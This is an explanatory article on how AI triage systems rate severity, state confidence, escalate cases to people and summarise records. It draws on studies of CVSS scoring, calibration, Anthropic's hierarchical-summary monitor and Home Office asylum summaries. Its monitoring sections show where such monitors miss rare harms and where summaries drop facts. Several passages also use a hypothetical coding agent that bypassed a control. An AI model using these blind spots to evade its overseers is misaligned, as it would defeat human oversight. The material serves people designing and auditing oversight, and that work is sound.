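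### People who disagree with themselves

Reviewers' own ratings vary, though comparing a model with a reviewer makes the reviewer look like a fixed standard. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who score vulnerabilities with CVSS. Each person scored four of eight flaws from short descriptions, which most participants found clear.

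In CVSS, the scope question is whether an attack affects anything beyond the security boundary of the faulty component. Researchers tested this question on five flaws, and for each one about 60% of people gave one answer and 40% the other. Another question is whether the victim has to do anything for the attack to work. When an attacker had planted harmful code in a web page, 58% answered yes and the rest no, because they disagreed about whether visiting a page counts as doing something. According to the official examples, it does, but about 30% of those surveyed had never read the documentation.

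Nine months later, 59 of the same people returned. Each rescored two flaws from the first round, mixed with two that were new to them, and 68% gave at least one of the repeated flaws a different severity. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed severity level. Everyday scoring is probably steadier, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that cause arguments and more than half of the participants work where colleagues always or often check their scores. However, people who had used CVSS for longer were no more likely to answer correctly.

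Expert organisations also differ. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46406* explains why the software company gave a score of 6.8 to a flaw in Claude Code, when NIST, the US standards agency, gave it 6.1. The flaw exposed the agent's responses to other users of the same computer. Red Hat rated the loss of confidentiality as high because those responses might contain passwords and keys. Both scores fall in the medium band, so anyone who received only the label would not know that they differed.

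### The same model, asked again

Language models can give different answers to the same case within minutes. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026), models assigned security flaws in Python code to standard categories three times under identical conditions. All three labels matched in 8% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Models that grade chatbot answers are also inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model on a common test gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

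Part of this instability comes from the randomness in how models normally choose their words. Users can reduce it by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. With that setting, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found at least 95.54% agreement over five runs for each of 12 models and three prompts. Repeatable labels can still be wrong, though, and can still depend on how the instructions are worded.

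*JudgeSense* (2026) tested whether rewording an instruction changes a model's judgements. It gave 25 models 880 items, each under two instructions with the same meaning but different wording. To account for ordinary randomness, it also measured how often each model agreed with itself when the wording was identical. Rewording reduced agreement below that baseline on all four tasks. Judgements were least stable on the task that used an ordered scale, as severity levels do.

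Running the model several times and taking the majority label helps, but it can take many runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model comparing pairs of answers needed 11 runs on average before the majority had a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 runs. The cases that reach a reviewer can also change when a scan is repeated. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of the image-processing library Pillow, which together reported 243 suspicious locations. Only 56 of them appeared in all ten scans. Locations that the model had judged faulty more than once within a scan were much more stable. Of these, 73% appeared in all ten scans, compared with 16% of those judged faulty only once. A triage system could tell the reviewer how many times the model judged a location faulty within a scan, with almost no extra work.

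Many of these experiments used small or older models, and none tested how consistently Claude rates the severity of the flaws it finds. The dashboard keeps only Claude's first rating, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the 225 disagreements in the table would have disappeared on a second run.

Noise could also make Claude look more biased than it is. A "critical" rating can only be wrong by being too high, so even a rater with no overall bias will seem to exaggerate at the top of the scale and understate at the bottom. The dashboard table shows some of this pattern, since the firms lowered 132 "critical" ratings but raised 35 of the 37 "medium" ratings they changed. Selecting serious flaws for the ledger could have the same effect. In Echo's set, however, six of the seven errors below "critical" were also too high, which suggests that Claude does overrate flaws by the standards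 of the people who maintain the code.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

More runs can reduce noise, but they would not have corrected the Temporal rating if every run had lacked the same facts about how people deploy the server. The remedy for a persistent disagreement depends on its cause.

When raters have the same facts and still disagree, vague definitions are the likely cause. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, people complained of missing context nine times when answering the scope question, but 67 times when answering the questions about damage. Longer descriptions would therefore do little for scope, which needs a clearer rule and worked examples. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did answer more accurately, though careful people may simply be more likely to consult them. The rule and examples can also be included in a model's instructions.

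When context is missing, someone has to supply it or the model has to state its assumptions. A handoff record for the MinIO flaw could have included the line "Credential needed: unknown", for a maintainer to fill in within seconds. For the coding agent, a field for "live or test server" would have spared the engineer a correction. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark for this kind of correction, in which a model is given a known flaw and its public score and must rescore the flaw for a particular package, service or configuration. The public score often reflects the worst case because one number has to cover everyone who uses the software.

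Some disagreements need no correction, because the raters are using severity for different purposes. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* uses severity to set publication deadlines for flaws reported from January 2027. Anthropic aims to publish details of high and critical flaws after 30 days and of all others after 45, unless a fix comes first, and will generally defer to the maintainers if they disagree about severity. A maintainer who chooses "medium" over "high" therefore gains 15 days before publication. In curl, according to daniel.haxx.se, the rating decides whether a report counts as a vulnerability, and anyone with a good argument can have it reassessed. A defender may have reason to rate the same flaw higher than its maintainer does, because an attacker may be able to combine it with others. Epoch AI, a research group, cites reports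 from two security companies that Mythos Preview could chain low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits.

Averaging such ratings would produce a number that suits nobody. It is better to keep them side by side, each with its author and purpose, as Anthropic's dashboard partly does. When one score has to serve every purpose, people are also tempted to choose inputs that give the rating they want. One respondent to the survey by Wunder and colleagues admitted claiming that an attack required physical access to the machine, just to make the formula return "low".

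Standards can also drift over time, which would tend to move ratings in one direction. Of the 51 severity levels that changed in the nine-month follow-up, 27 went up and 24 went down, so these people were probably inconsistent rather than growing stricter or more lenient. A triage team can run the same check by having the model and the reviewers periodically re-rate a fixed set of old cases without seeing the earlier ratings.

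The team also needs to record which version of the scale and of the model produced each rating. The MinIO flaw scores 4.9 on version 3.1 of CVSS and 6.9 on version 4.0, so average scores could rise after a switch even if the flaws were no worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models, and its tests include four releases from one model family. A company that replaces its triage model every few months should have each new model rate the old cases before comparing this quarter's count of "critical" flags with last quarter's.

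## What does a confidence level tell the reviewer?

The handoff record for the coding agent gave a confidence level of 80%. The engineer can rely on that figure only if about 80% of the flags given that confidence level turn out to be right. A system is well calibrated if this holds at every confidence level. A single case can't show whether it does, because the agent either bypassed a control or didn't, so a team has to check many past flags for which it now knows the answer.

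Suppose the company does this for 200 flags:

| Stated confidence | Flags | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 5 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of flags in each row: (100 × 15 + 60 × 5 + 40 × 0) / 200 = 9 percentage points, usually written as 0.09. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0. The result depends partly on how the flags are grouped, and small groups make it noisy. For example, two more errors among the 40 flags in the bottom row would create a five-point gap there.

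A low calibration error doesn't make a system useful. The 200 flags were right 74.5% of the time overall, so a system that put 74.5% on every flag would have no calibration error, yet it would give the reviewer no help in deciding which flags to doubt. The Brier score detects this fault too. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judgement was right and 0 if it was wrong. If a system states p when its chance of being right is q, its expected score is

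q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A lower score is better. On the right-hand side, (p − q)² is the penalty for miscalibration. It is zero only when p equals q, so a system gains nothing by exaggerating. The other term, q(1 − q), shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1, which rewards a system for separating sound judgements from doubtful ones. The system in the table scores 0.196. Replacing its figures with 80%, 75% and 60% would lower that to 0.184. Putting 74.5% on every flag would score 0.190, so the system currently does worse than one that can't distinguish between its flags.

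That correction works only if higher figures go with better judgements, which can be true even when the figures are badly wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving, with a probability for each. On the 87 valid problems that were still open, the average probability was 62%. The model solved nine, or 10%, and its calibration error was 0.51. But it solved three of the eight problems it had put in the 80s and only two of the 42 it had put in the 50s. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher figure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone with limited time could sensibly start at the top of such a list, but anyone who assumed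 the model would solve every problem it had put at 80% or more would have been wrong about six of the nine.

### Where the figure comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate. If the instructions restrict the answer to a single token, such as "yes" or "no", the probability of that token can serve as a confidence level. For a longer answer, a developer can ask the model whether the answer is true and use the probability of "true". For many commercial models, outsiders can't see these probabilities.

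Asking for a number from 0 to 100 is simpler and works with any model, but the results are very uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than guessing, and the worst scored 0.367. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got nearly 30% of the answers wrong but still scored 0.105, because the volunteer generally stated low confidence in the wrong answers.

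Newer models also differ widely. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models a folder of documents to search and asked each model 41 finance and insurance questions, three times per question. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave at least 90% confidence on all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, and was right on 83%. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave at least 90% on 97 answers, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of these were right.

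Fable 5 looks well calibrated on that evidence, but its confidence levels were less reliable in the 80s. It gave 46 answers a confidence in that range across the easy version of the test and a harder one with irrelevant documents mixed in, and only 30 (65%) were right. The sample is small and includes repeats of the same questions. Still, a reviewer who had found this model's 95% accurate would have been wrong to assume that its 85% was too.

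Stated confidence may be less reliable in small models, which often serve as the first filter in a triage system. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. How widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens separates right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence does.

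A model's internal activity may still contain the information that its stated confidence lacks. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear readout of this activity gives a well-calibrated estimate of the model's accuracy. The stated confidence follows an almost unrelated pattern. When the researchers steered the internal activity so that the stated confidence matched the estimate, calibration error fell substantially. This requires inspecting and altering the model's internals, which developers can do but most companies that buy a triage service cannot.

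Agreement is a third source of confidence. Among repeated runs of one model, as in the Pillow scans, it measures stability rather than accuracy.

Accepting a label because two different models agree on it might be safe for "self-care" but far too lax for urgent messages. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* simulated a system that accepts a label when two models agree and sends the message to a person when they don't. For the five pairs of models tested, people would have received 32% to 43% of the messages. When a pair agreed, the label was right only 54% to 60% of the time. Agreement on "self-care" was reliable, but when two models agreed that a message was urgent, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

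Sánchez found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43 under the original marking and 0.21 under a provisional re-marking (0 means no relation). The size of the overlap is uncertain, but any overlap makes a second model's agreement weaker evidence.

These sources can complement one another. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied language models that decide whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. They trained a small statistical model to predict whether each decision was right, using token probabilities, stated confidence and the language model's own marks for inconclusive cases. For most of the language models, leaving out the token probabilities worsened the results most. Leaving out stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%, so even a poor confidence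 figure added useful information. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering inflated their confidence and made calibration worse.

### When to send a case to a person

Let c be the chance that the machine's judgement is right, E the cost of acting on a wrong judgement and R the cost of a review. Letting a case through costs (1 − c)E on average. Sending it to a person costs R, provided that the reviewer corrects every error. The system should therefore escalate when

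(1 − c)E > R, or equivalently c < 1 − R/E.

If an error counts as a loss of 10 and a review as a loss of 1, the system should send a case to the reviewer when its confidence is below 90%. A case at 95% has an expected loss of 0.5, so the system lets it through without review. But if the judgements marked 95% are right only 80% of the time, the average loss is 2 per case, twice the loss from a review. The reviewer can't see this on her screen, because these cases never reach her.

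GPT-5.6-sol's results show how this could happen. The model gave all 123 of its answers in the easier test a confidence level of at least 90%, so the rule would have sent none of them to a person. Sánchez's grader marked 21 of them wrong. At the same prices, those errors would have cost 210, while reviewing every answer would have cost 123. Sánchez warns that the grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording. If it did so for nine or more of the 21, skipping the reviews would have been cheaper. Moving the cut-off would help little, because the model's confidence levels are so close together. The team would do better to treat every such answer as about 83% likely to be right until it has a way to tell which ones are more likely to be wrong.

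The cut-off also depends on how much harm an error would do. If an error does 100 units of harm rather than 10, the cut-off rises to 99%, so a single cut-off for a whole queue makes sense only when all mistakes are about equally harmful. Very high cut-offs are also the hardest to check. A team should expect only one error among 100 judgements that are each 99% likely to be right, and it would need many hundreds of known outcomes to distinguish 99% from 97% reliably.

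Reviewers miss errors too. If they catch only a share d of them, a review saves (1 − c)dE on average, and the cut-off becomes 1 − R/(dE). With the original prices and a reviewer who catches half the errors, the cut-off falls from 90% to 80%. By this arithmetic, a company whose reviewers are tired should send them fewer cases and choose the most doubtful ones. It should also worry more about the quality of the machine, since escalation protects the company less.

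Bachar and colleagues applied a cost rule to their moderation decisions. They based the cost of a missed error on the customers a company would expect to lose, and a review cost about 64% as much. In one set of roughly 900 text decisions by GPT-4o mini, 150 of them wrong, the best single signal sent 331 decisions to people, while the combined signals sent 148. The reported cost fell from $132 to $38, compared with $127 for escalating nothing.

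Those totals overstate the savings because the formula adds the cost of each missed error and also subtracts the cost of each error a reviewer catches. Counting only the costs of reviews and missed errors, based on the published figures, gives about $219 for the best single signal, $123 for the combined signals and $127 for escalating nothing. Combining the signals still avoided many needless reviews, but even good escalation can save very little when a review costs almost two-thirds as much as the mistake it might prevent. On a harder set of videos, the combined signals saved nothing over the best single signal for any of the three open-weight models.

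Asking the model again would be cheaper than asking a person. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026), in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, tried this with a model that decides from titles and abstracts which papers belong in a medical review. If the model reported low or medium confidence, or used words such as "unclear", a second prompt gave it a separate classifier's assessment and asked it to reconsider. About 22% of the papers qualified for this second pass, and the model changed none of its decisions.

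Rahgozar and Mortezaagha conclude that such models can't triage their own uncertain judgements, but their figures suggest that the second prompt may never have reached the model. A second prompt for 22% of the papers should have increased the average input by at least a fifth, yet the two-pass design used an average of 262 input tokens per paper, against 264 for a single pass. The two-pass design also scored slightly better on one accuracy measure, which is odd if it began with the same prompt and changed nothing. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence against second passes.

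### What readers make of "likely"

Even a well-calibrated judgement can mislead if the reader misunderstands it. Many systems and organisations express confidence in words, which readers interpret differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes how one person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%, although each person's own interpretation is fairly consistent.

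Official scales also differ on what "likely" means. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists it as 66% to 100% on the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 60% to 90% at NATO and 55% to 80% at US intelligence agencies. An 85% chance is therefore "likely" on the first three scales and "very likely" on the US one.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability the authors had in mind. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers' answers matched the panel's definitions 27% of the time when the sentences came with a link to the panel's table of definitions, and 40% when the numbers stood beside the words. People opened the table about one time in eight. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific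 Assessments*, summarising this research, notes that readers underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. A reviewer with the same habit would give too little weight to a flag marked "very likely" and too much to one marked "very unlikely".

Part of the trouble may be that the ranges in the IPCC's scale overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Wintle and colleagues therefore ran a similar test with the American scale, which has separate ranges. They asked 924 people for the lowest and highest probability that the writer of an intelligence report might have meant, and measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% when the range followed the word in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A link to a table, or numbers that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the word, helped much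 less.

These were members of the public, and a company can train its reviewers, but training may not be enough. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, who learn to attach specific numbers to phrases, still varied their interpretations with context as much as other people did. Putting the number in the sentence is also cheaper than training everyone who might read it.

When a system gives no confidence level, readers infer one from the prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and usually an explanation, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. When participants read the model's ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated the answers' accuracy.

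People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, they were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, while the models' token probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about reliability that the explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

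Some of the overestimation may come from the study's design. The researchers chose questions that covered the full range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, less often than people may have come to expect. The choice of questions can't explain why participants failed to tell right answers from wrong ones. The models were also old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), and most participants were not experts in the subjects, unlike a security engineer reading about her own company's servers.

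Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording, so that explanations opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the researchers analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's token probabilities, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate, because they didn't know enough to find the right answer when they doubted the model.

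### Likelihood and evidence

"High confidence" is more ambiguous still, since it may describe how probable a conclusion is or how good the evidence for it is. US intelligence agencies have a rule about this. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees those agencies and better known as ICD 203, sets a scale for likelihood:

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
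| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

In the directive, confidence refers to the basis for a judgement: the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Under the directive, they should also state what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, which new facts would change it.

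Two flags with the same probability can call for different reviews, depending on why the system is unsure. Suppose two flags on coding agents each have a 50% chance of being real. For the first, the system had the whole log, but the company's rules leave it unclear whether the agent was allowed to borrow a token. For the second, the system never received the engineer's messages. Reading those messages might settle the second case in a minute, but the first can't be settled until someone clarifies the rule. The escalation formula assumes that a review resolves the doubt, and nobody can tell from "50%" alone whether it can.

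The agencies have struggled to apply their own rule. In a 2019 critique, which ODNI released in 2024, the National Intelligence University (NIU) found that agencies disagreed about the criteria for "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence and that the levels confused senior readers. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The directive lists what confidence may rest on but doesn't define the three levels.

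The NIU critique also argues that likelihood and confidence are distinct but not fully separable. In its example, an analyst writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but claims only low confidence in that judgement. This makes no sense, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty. A triage system with separate fields for likelihood and confidence could produce the same contradiction, for instance "98% likely" beside "weak evidence". A simple check could catch such records before a reviewer receives them.

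### Numbers, words and reasons

The main argument for numbers is that a team can check them. It can compare 80% with the share of flags that turned out to be right, correct the figure and use it in the escalation rule. It cannot do this with "fairly confident" unless someone first assigns that phrase a range. Many people still prefer words because a number can make a judgement seem more rigorous than it is. This worry is reasonable for a figure such as 83% that a model has produced on request and nobody has tested. It applies less to a figure based on the record of past flags.

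Words have their own strengths. Readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues responded sensibly to "I am not sure", and a sentence can describe weak evidence, which a percentage can't. Words and numbers also work well together, as the 66% overlap in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues suggests. A handoff record might therefore read "likely (45 of the last 60 flags at this level were right)", which is short and shows how many past flags the figure is based on. Whether any of these formats leads reviewers to rely on the machine when they should is a separate question.

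When a model states why it is unsure, the reviewer can act on the reason. Bachar and colleagues let their language models mark a case as inconclusive because the evidence was missing or ambiguous, or because the policy was unclear. Cases with evidence problems, such as a video without a transcript, go to senior reviewers, while gaps in the policy go to the people who write it. Removing these marks raised costs for some of the models, most visibly for two versions of Gemini. The experiment measured how well the marks helped to predict errors, but it did not test whether moderators made better decisions after reading them.

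A reason can also direct the reviewer to one part of a long case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a document a person should judge when an AI has already assessed all of them. Under a linear model, the value of asking about one part is how much human judgement on that part varies in ways the AI's assessment doesn't predict, multiplied by how strongly that variation bears on the outcome. A large gap between the AI's judgement and people's doesn't by itself make a part worth asking about, because if the AI is always too generous by the same amount, a simple correction will remove the error without anyone's help.

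Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, splitting the assessment of each paper into ten aspects such as originality and clarity. Human judgements on three well-chosen aspects, together with the AI's assessments, predicted a paper's average score almost as well as human judgements on all ten. The human judgements came from a language model's reading of old reviews, so the result probably overstates how well the method works. The same three aspects were also the best choice for every paper in this data, which suggests that a triage team might get much of the benefit by giving its reviewers a short, fixed list of questions.

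In the coding agent case, "80%, because the log doesn't include the engineer's instructions" would point the reviewer to the one fact that could reverse the verdict. The reason should stay about that short, because longer explanations raised people's trust without improving their judgement. It also needs testing, since a model can give a plausible reason that has little to do with where its errors come from. A team could compare how often flags with each stated reason turn out to be wrong, and check whether supplying the missing information changes the answer.

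## What do machine-written summaries leave out or get wrong?

The briefing in the invented case was accurate, but it left out the message at step 40 in which the engineer allowed the agent any access it needed.

Any short summary of 412 steps leaves out nearly all of them, but an omission does harm only when the missing fact would have changed the reviewer's decision. Summaries can also contain inventions, statements that nothing in the source supports. Researchers often call these hallucinations when a language model produces them. A summary has false emphasis when every statement in it is true but minor matters crowd out major ones. It can also lose a disagreement by giving only one version when two sources conflict.

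| Fault | Example in the coding agent's briefing | Can the engineer detect it from the summary alone? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No mention of the message at step 40 | Only if she already expects such a message, or a field on the form is blank | Reading beyond the linked steps |
| Invention | "The agent then deleted the login record", which never happened | Only if it clashes with another line or with something she knows | Opening the cited step |
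| False emphasis | Four sentences on the token and none but the last, half a line long, on the server holding only test data | Rarely, since each statement is true | Comparing the summary with the whole log, or a random part of it |
| Lost disagreement | "The agent had no permission", although the engineer who set the task says it had | No | Both versions, each with its source |

Links to evidence help most against invented details, because the engineer can open the cited step and see that the detail isn't there. They help much less against the other faults, because a link can only lead to something the summary mentions.

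### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer by clicking and typing. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest in their adverts.

Suppose a tester and a fraudster each make 500 clicks, and a classifier gives every click a harm score of 0.02. The two users then have the same average score, the same maximum and no violations. No way of combining the scores can separate them, because the scores don't record what either user clicked. A line of text such as "clicked an advert on a shopping site" does record this, and 500 such lines from one account look suspicious.

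*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic in February 2025, describes a monitoring method in which a model first summarizes each interaction, meaning a user's prompt and Claude's response, in a few hundred tokens. The original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and include images. Each summary has a set structure covering the user's intent, any real-world outcome and details such as the language used.

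Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt. In the second step, a model reads them together, usually from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern of use and its possible harms. Its instructions define tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the tier it assigns to the user's activity determines whether a person looks at the case. The report also cites representative interactions so the reviewer can check the model's conclusions against the originals.

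The instructions also tell the model to flag plainly harmful behaviour that the tiers don't describe. The system therefore flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list of harms didn't explicitly cover. A classifier trained only on the listed harms might well have missed them.

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team checked the summaries from the first step against the original interactions, which came from real users and from colleagues deliberately testing the system. They rated whether each summary was accurate and complete as yes, mostly, partially or no. Of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 96% scored "mostly" or better for accuracy and 98% did for completeness. "Mostly" allows for minor faults, so these are the shares good enough for judging harm, and the share of flawless summaries may be lower. The raters worked for the company that built the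 system, and the model is now two years old.

At a 4% fault rate, a report on 100 interactions draws on four seriously inaccurate summaries on average if faults are random, and the chance that it draws on at least one is 98% (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). These errors hardly matter for a click farm, where the other 96 summaries show the same pattern, but they could matter a great deal for a user who made one dangerous purchase among 99 ordinary ones. Faults that aren't random are worse, because if the first step always drops a certain kind of detail, the second step can't recover it.

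The reports from the second step are harder to check. A rater can compare one summary with one interaction, but a statement such as "this account appears to be testing its own website" is an inference from hundreds of interactions, and no single interaction can confirm or refute it. The Safeguards team therefore checked these reports during its work. A reviewer read the report, and if she agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, she opened the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other interactions. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable as a guide to how people were using the system.

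The random sample is a useful precaution because the model picks its own citations and might pick unrepresentative ones. But the sample can easily miss rare events. If 2% of a user's interactions are harmful and the report misses them, a random sample of 20 has only a one-in-three chance of including any.

More importantly, reviewers opened the originals only when the report already looked bad, so Anthropic learns much less from the procedure about what the system misses. Reading the originals for a random sample of harmless-looking reports would help, but Sumers and colleagues point out that having people read unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at this scale.

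### Asylum interviews

Caseworkers at the UK Home Office decide asylum claims partly from interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The department has built a tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, that uses a language model to condense the transcript into a short document. The tool produces only this summary, with no category, severity or confidence level.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers had the AI tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. Across both trials, caseworkers logged their own work on 429 cases. Those with the tool spent on average 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

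In one trial, technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers received it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Yet 23% of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey were not fully confident in the remaining summaries, and only 42% thought they gave the right amount of information. The summaries had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the trial technically simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result.

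A spot check found that decisions in the two groups were of similar quality. This is mildly reassuring about good summaries, although the evaluation doesn't give the size of the check. The check can't show how bad summaries affect caseworkers' decisions, because the specialists had already removed them.

The tool went live on 27 April 2026. Alex Norris (2026), then the minister responsible, told Parliament in a written answer titled *Asylum* that caseworkers must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, sees a contradiction. The 23 minutes had been spent reading transcripts, so on this view the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is slightly overstated, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, and caseworkers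 in the trial described the summary as a refresher. But the trial measured only how long caseworkers took, so it can't show whether they read faster or skipped pages.

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live use. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's news report *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed the first assessment. The specialists then examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against the tool, compares both figures with the 9% in the trial.

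The comparison is shaky because the tests were different. In the trial, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Under the later marking rule, which Illingworth quotes from a freedom of information response, a summary fails if it is useless for getting oriented in the case or scores 2 or below for consistency. The specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a poor relevance score alone can't fail a summary. A specialist who notices a serious omission may still mark the summary as useless, so some summaries with serious omissions probably do fail. But the failure rate could understate omissions, which are the fault caseworkers are least able to see.

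Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. The number checked matters more than the share when estimating a failure rate. A random sample of 203 with 15% failures puts the true rate at roughly 10% to 20%, whether the total is 5,000 or 70,000. However, it is unclear how the specialists chose their 203, and checking a sample does not help claimants whose summaries were not checked.

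The total of about 70,000 is estimated from the department's usual monthly caseload. If each case had a summary and the sample was representative, about 10,000 unfit summaries went to caseworkers in four months. According to Illingworth, caseworkers sent seven reports to the inbox for bad summaries in four months. Illingworth notes that voluntary reporting always misses a lot. Busy caseworkers may also have noticed faults and carried on. Still, so few reports is what one would expect if caseworkers can't see most faults when they read the summaries.

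Errors may also affect some claimants more than others. Open Rights Group points out that nobody outside the department knows how the errors in the trial were spread across nationalities, languages and complex cases.

Claimants are the people most likely to notice a missing fact, but they never see the summary and can correct only the interview record. The Home Office doesn't tell them that it uses the tool. In March 2026, three barristers concluded that failing to tell them is probably unlawful and that claimants have a right to see the summaries, as EIN reported in *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*. The barristers also warned that caseworkers who rely on a summary may overlook evidence they are legally required to consider. Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion, which is legal advice and isn't binding.

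The UK's borders and immigration inspector may inspect the Home Office's AI asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a report that the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and can't use the tools in isolation, and that it will publish updated evaluations.

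### Notes between doctors

When an emergency department admits a patient to a ward, its doctors write a handoff note for the ward team, who need to know the patient's history, the possible diagnoses, the treatment so far and the plan. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared machine-written notes with those that doctors at a New York hospital had written for the same patients.

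The system used fixed rules to copy test results, vital signs and medications from the patient's file, and a language model to write the history, the possible diagnoses and the plan. Three experienced emergency doctors then read the machine's note and the doctor's note for each of 50 patients. They scored the notes for quality and safety, each from 1 to 5. On the safety scale, 1 meant a threat to life and 5 meant no identified risk. For the safety scores, they assumed the worst case, in which the machine's note replaced the doctor's and nobody corrected it.

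| Average score out of 5 | Machine-written | Doctor-written |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Curation (roughly, choosing what to include) | 4.24 | 4.76 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Overall safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The doctors found few invented details in the machine-written notes, and judged that those few carried mild risk or none. Omissions and faulty logic worried them more. In 13 of their 150 ratings, they thought an omission could lead to level 2 harm, one step below a threat to life, and in 11 they gave faulty logic the same score. No doctor-written note got a 2 for either fault. Each note had three ratings, so the 13 ratings for omissions could come from as few as five notes.

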